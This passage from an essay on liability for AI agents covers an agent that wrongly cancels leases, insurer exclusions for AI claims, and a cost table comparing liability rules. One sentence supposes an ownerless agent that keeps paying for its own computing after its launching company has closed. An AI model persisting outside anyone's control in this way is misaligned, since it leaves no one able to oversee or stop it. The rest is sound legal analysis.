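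Diamantis's proposal works well when the manager is a subsidiary that exists only on paper, because the parent company controls the agent and takes the savings, and so would count as the employer. It fails if the manager is an independent start-up with no rich parent. Ayres and Balkin would still let the tenant sue the vendor or the model developer, but only if that company fell below the objective standard. Kolt's registers of agents would show her whom to sue but would not ensure that the defendant could pay.

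Beckers and Teubner's proposal is the most vulnerable here, because their rule for delegated tasks makes the user "exclusively liable". If the user couldn't pay, the tenant would get nothing, even if the vendor was wealthy. Their industry fund would pay regardless of any one company's finances, but only for harm from interacting programs. There is a good case for having the fund also pay when the user is insolvent.

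Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the Automated Vehicles Act makes financial soundness a condition of authorisation. Both address the risk that a company cannot pay for harm before the harm occurs. The EU directive partly addresses this risk by making several companies each liable for the whole loss and by allowing governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

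None of these rules covers an agent that nobody runs. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner, and proposes a credit system for AI. For example, an agent might keep paying for its own computing after the company that launched it had closed. Developers would then be the only plausible defendants, unless anyone could download the model.

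### What insurers exclude

Whether a victim gets paid often depends on insurance, and insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. The standard US general liability policy covers wrongful eviction by or on behalf of a landlord, so it would probably pay the tenant if a clerk had made an honest mistake. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A manager whose insurer added the broadest exclusion would have to pay the $40,000 itself.

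Other policies also have gaps. The law professor Renee Henson explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, an article on injuries from algorithms, that existing business policies typically exclude mental and emotional harm and define the events they cover narrowly. She adds that plaintiffs tend to sue defendants who have insurance and to word their claims to fit the policy. An AI exclusion could therefore leave the tenant without a lawyer, since few lawyers would take a $40,000 case against a small manager that could not pay.

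If courts treated the agent as an employee, as Diamantis proposes, that would change who is liable but not the insurance policy, so the exclusion would still apply. Requiring insurance, as Weil proposes, would in effect ban any system that no insurer would cover. That may be right for the most dangerous systems, because an insurer's refusal is evidence about the risk, but it would be excessive for an agent that manages apartments.

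Insurers should find it easier to cover such an agent than an advanced model's small chance of disaster, because they can set premiums from a record like five errors in 200 cancellations, at $40,000 each. Henson expects new liability to create demand for specialised policies, and an insurer that sold one could require the $50 check as a condition. Such policies depend on managers keeping good records and on courts holding managers liable often enough that they want cover.

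### Whether strict rules deter useful agents

Companies object that strict liability would discourage them from deploying AI that helps people on balance. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, whose makers cannot control what users do with it, and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a model developer that had to pay for every wrongful eviction might prefer to manage the apartments itself. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the new directive's presumptions, and participants at a meeting in Brussels in March 2026 warned of more litigation, according to Faegre Drinker.

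Supporters reply that manufacturers of other goods are subject to such rules. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, said of an exploding phone charger that "we never call it innovative". The comparison works for products that ought never to fail, but it is weaker for an agent that replaces clerks, because clerks make mistakes too.

Suppose the manager's clerks wrongly cancel three leases a year, two of them carelessly. An agent would save $100,000 in wages but make more errors. If it makes five, the extra harm is $80,000, so replacing the clerks produces a net gain of $20,000. If it makes six, the extra harm is $120,000, and the result is a net loss of $20,000. Assume that three of the five errors, or four of the six, would count as careless if a person had made them. The table shows what a manager that cares only about its own costs would do.

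| Manager's liability | Agent that makes five errors | Agent that makes six errors |
|---|---|---|
| Careless errors by clerks, none by the agent | Uses it | Uses it |
| Careless errors by clerks, and errors by the agent that would be careless in a clerk | Uses it | Uses it |
| Careless errors by clerks, and every error by the agent | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Every error by either | Uses it | Rejects it |

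The companies are right that applying strict liability only to machines can keep a useful agent from being adopted (third row). Under present law, a careful manager is not liable for the agent's errors and so adopts even the harmful agent (first row). Diamantis's proposal makes the manager pay for more of the harm, but not enough to change the manager's decision in this example (second row).

Only the rule in the last row gives the right result in both cases, because the manager bears the full cost of mistakes whoever makes them. The example leaves out legal fees and assumes that every victim sues, so real results would be less clear-cut. The landlord in the tenant's case was already subject to this rule, because a lease binds him whether a clerk or a program causes the breach.
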